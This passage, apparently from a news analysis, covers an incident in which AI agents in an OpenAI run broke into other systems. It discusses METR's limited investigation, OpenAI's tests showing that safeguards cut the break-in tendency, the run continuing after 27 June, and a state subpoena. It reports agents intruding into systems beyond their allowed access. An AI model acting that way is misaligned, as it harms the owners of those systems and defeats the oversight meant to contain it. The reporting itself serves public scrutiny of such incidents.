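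OpenAI has better evidence about the conditions the agents were working in. In tests after the incident, a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. A deployment lead can act on that result without knowing the agents' motives. The result is less useful to people running capability tests, because they remove safeguards on purpose and so have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

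Even an investigation with all the access METR asked for might not explain why the run continued after 27 June, because METR's questions were mainly about models and training, and its agreement excluded OpenAI's response. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. Outside pressure may lead OpenAI to disclose more. Axios reported in August that the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.
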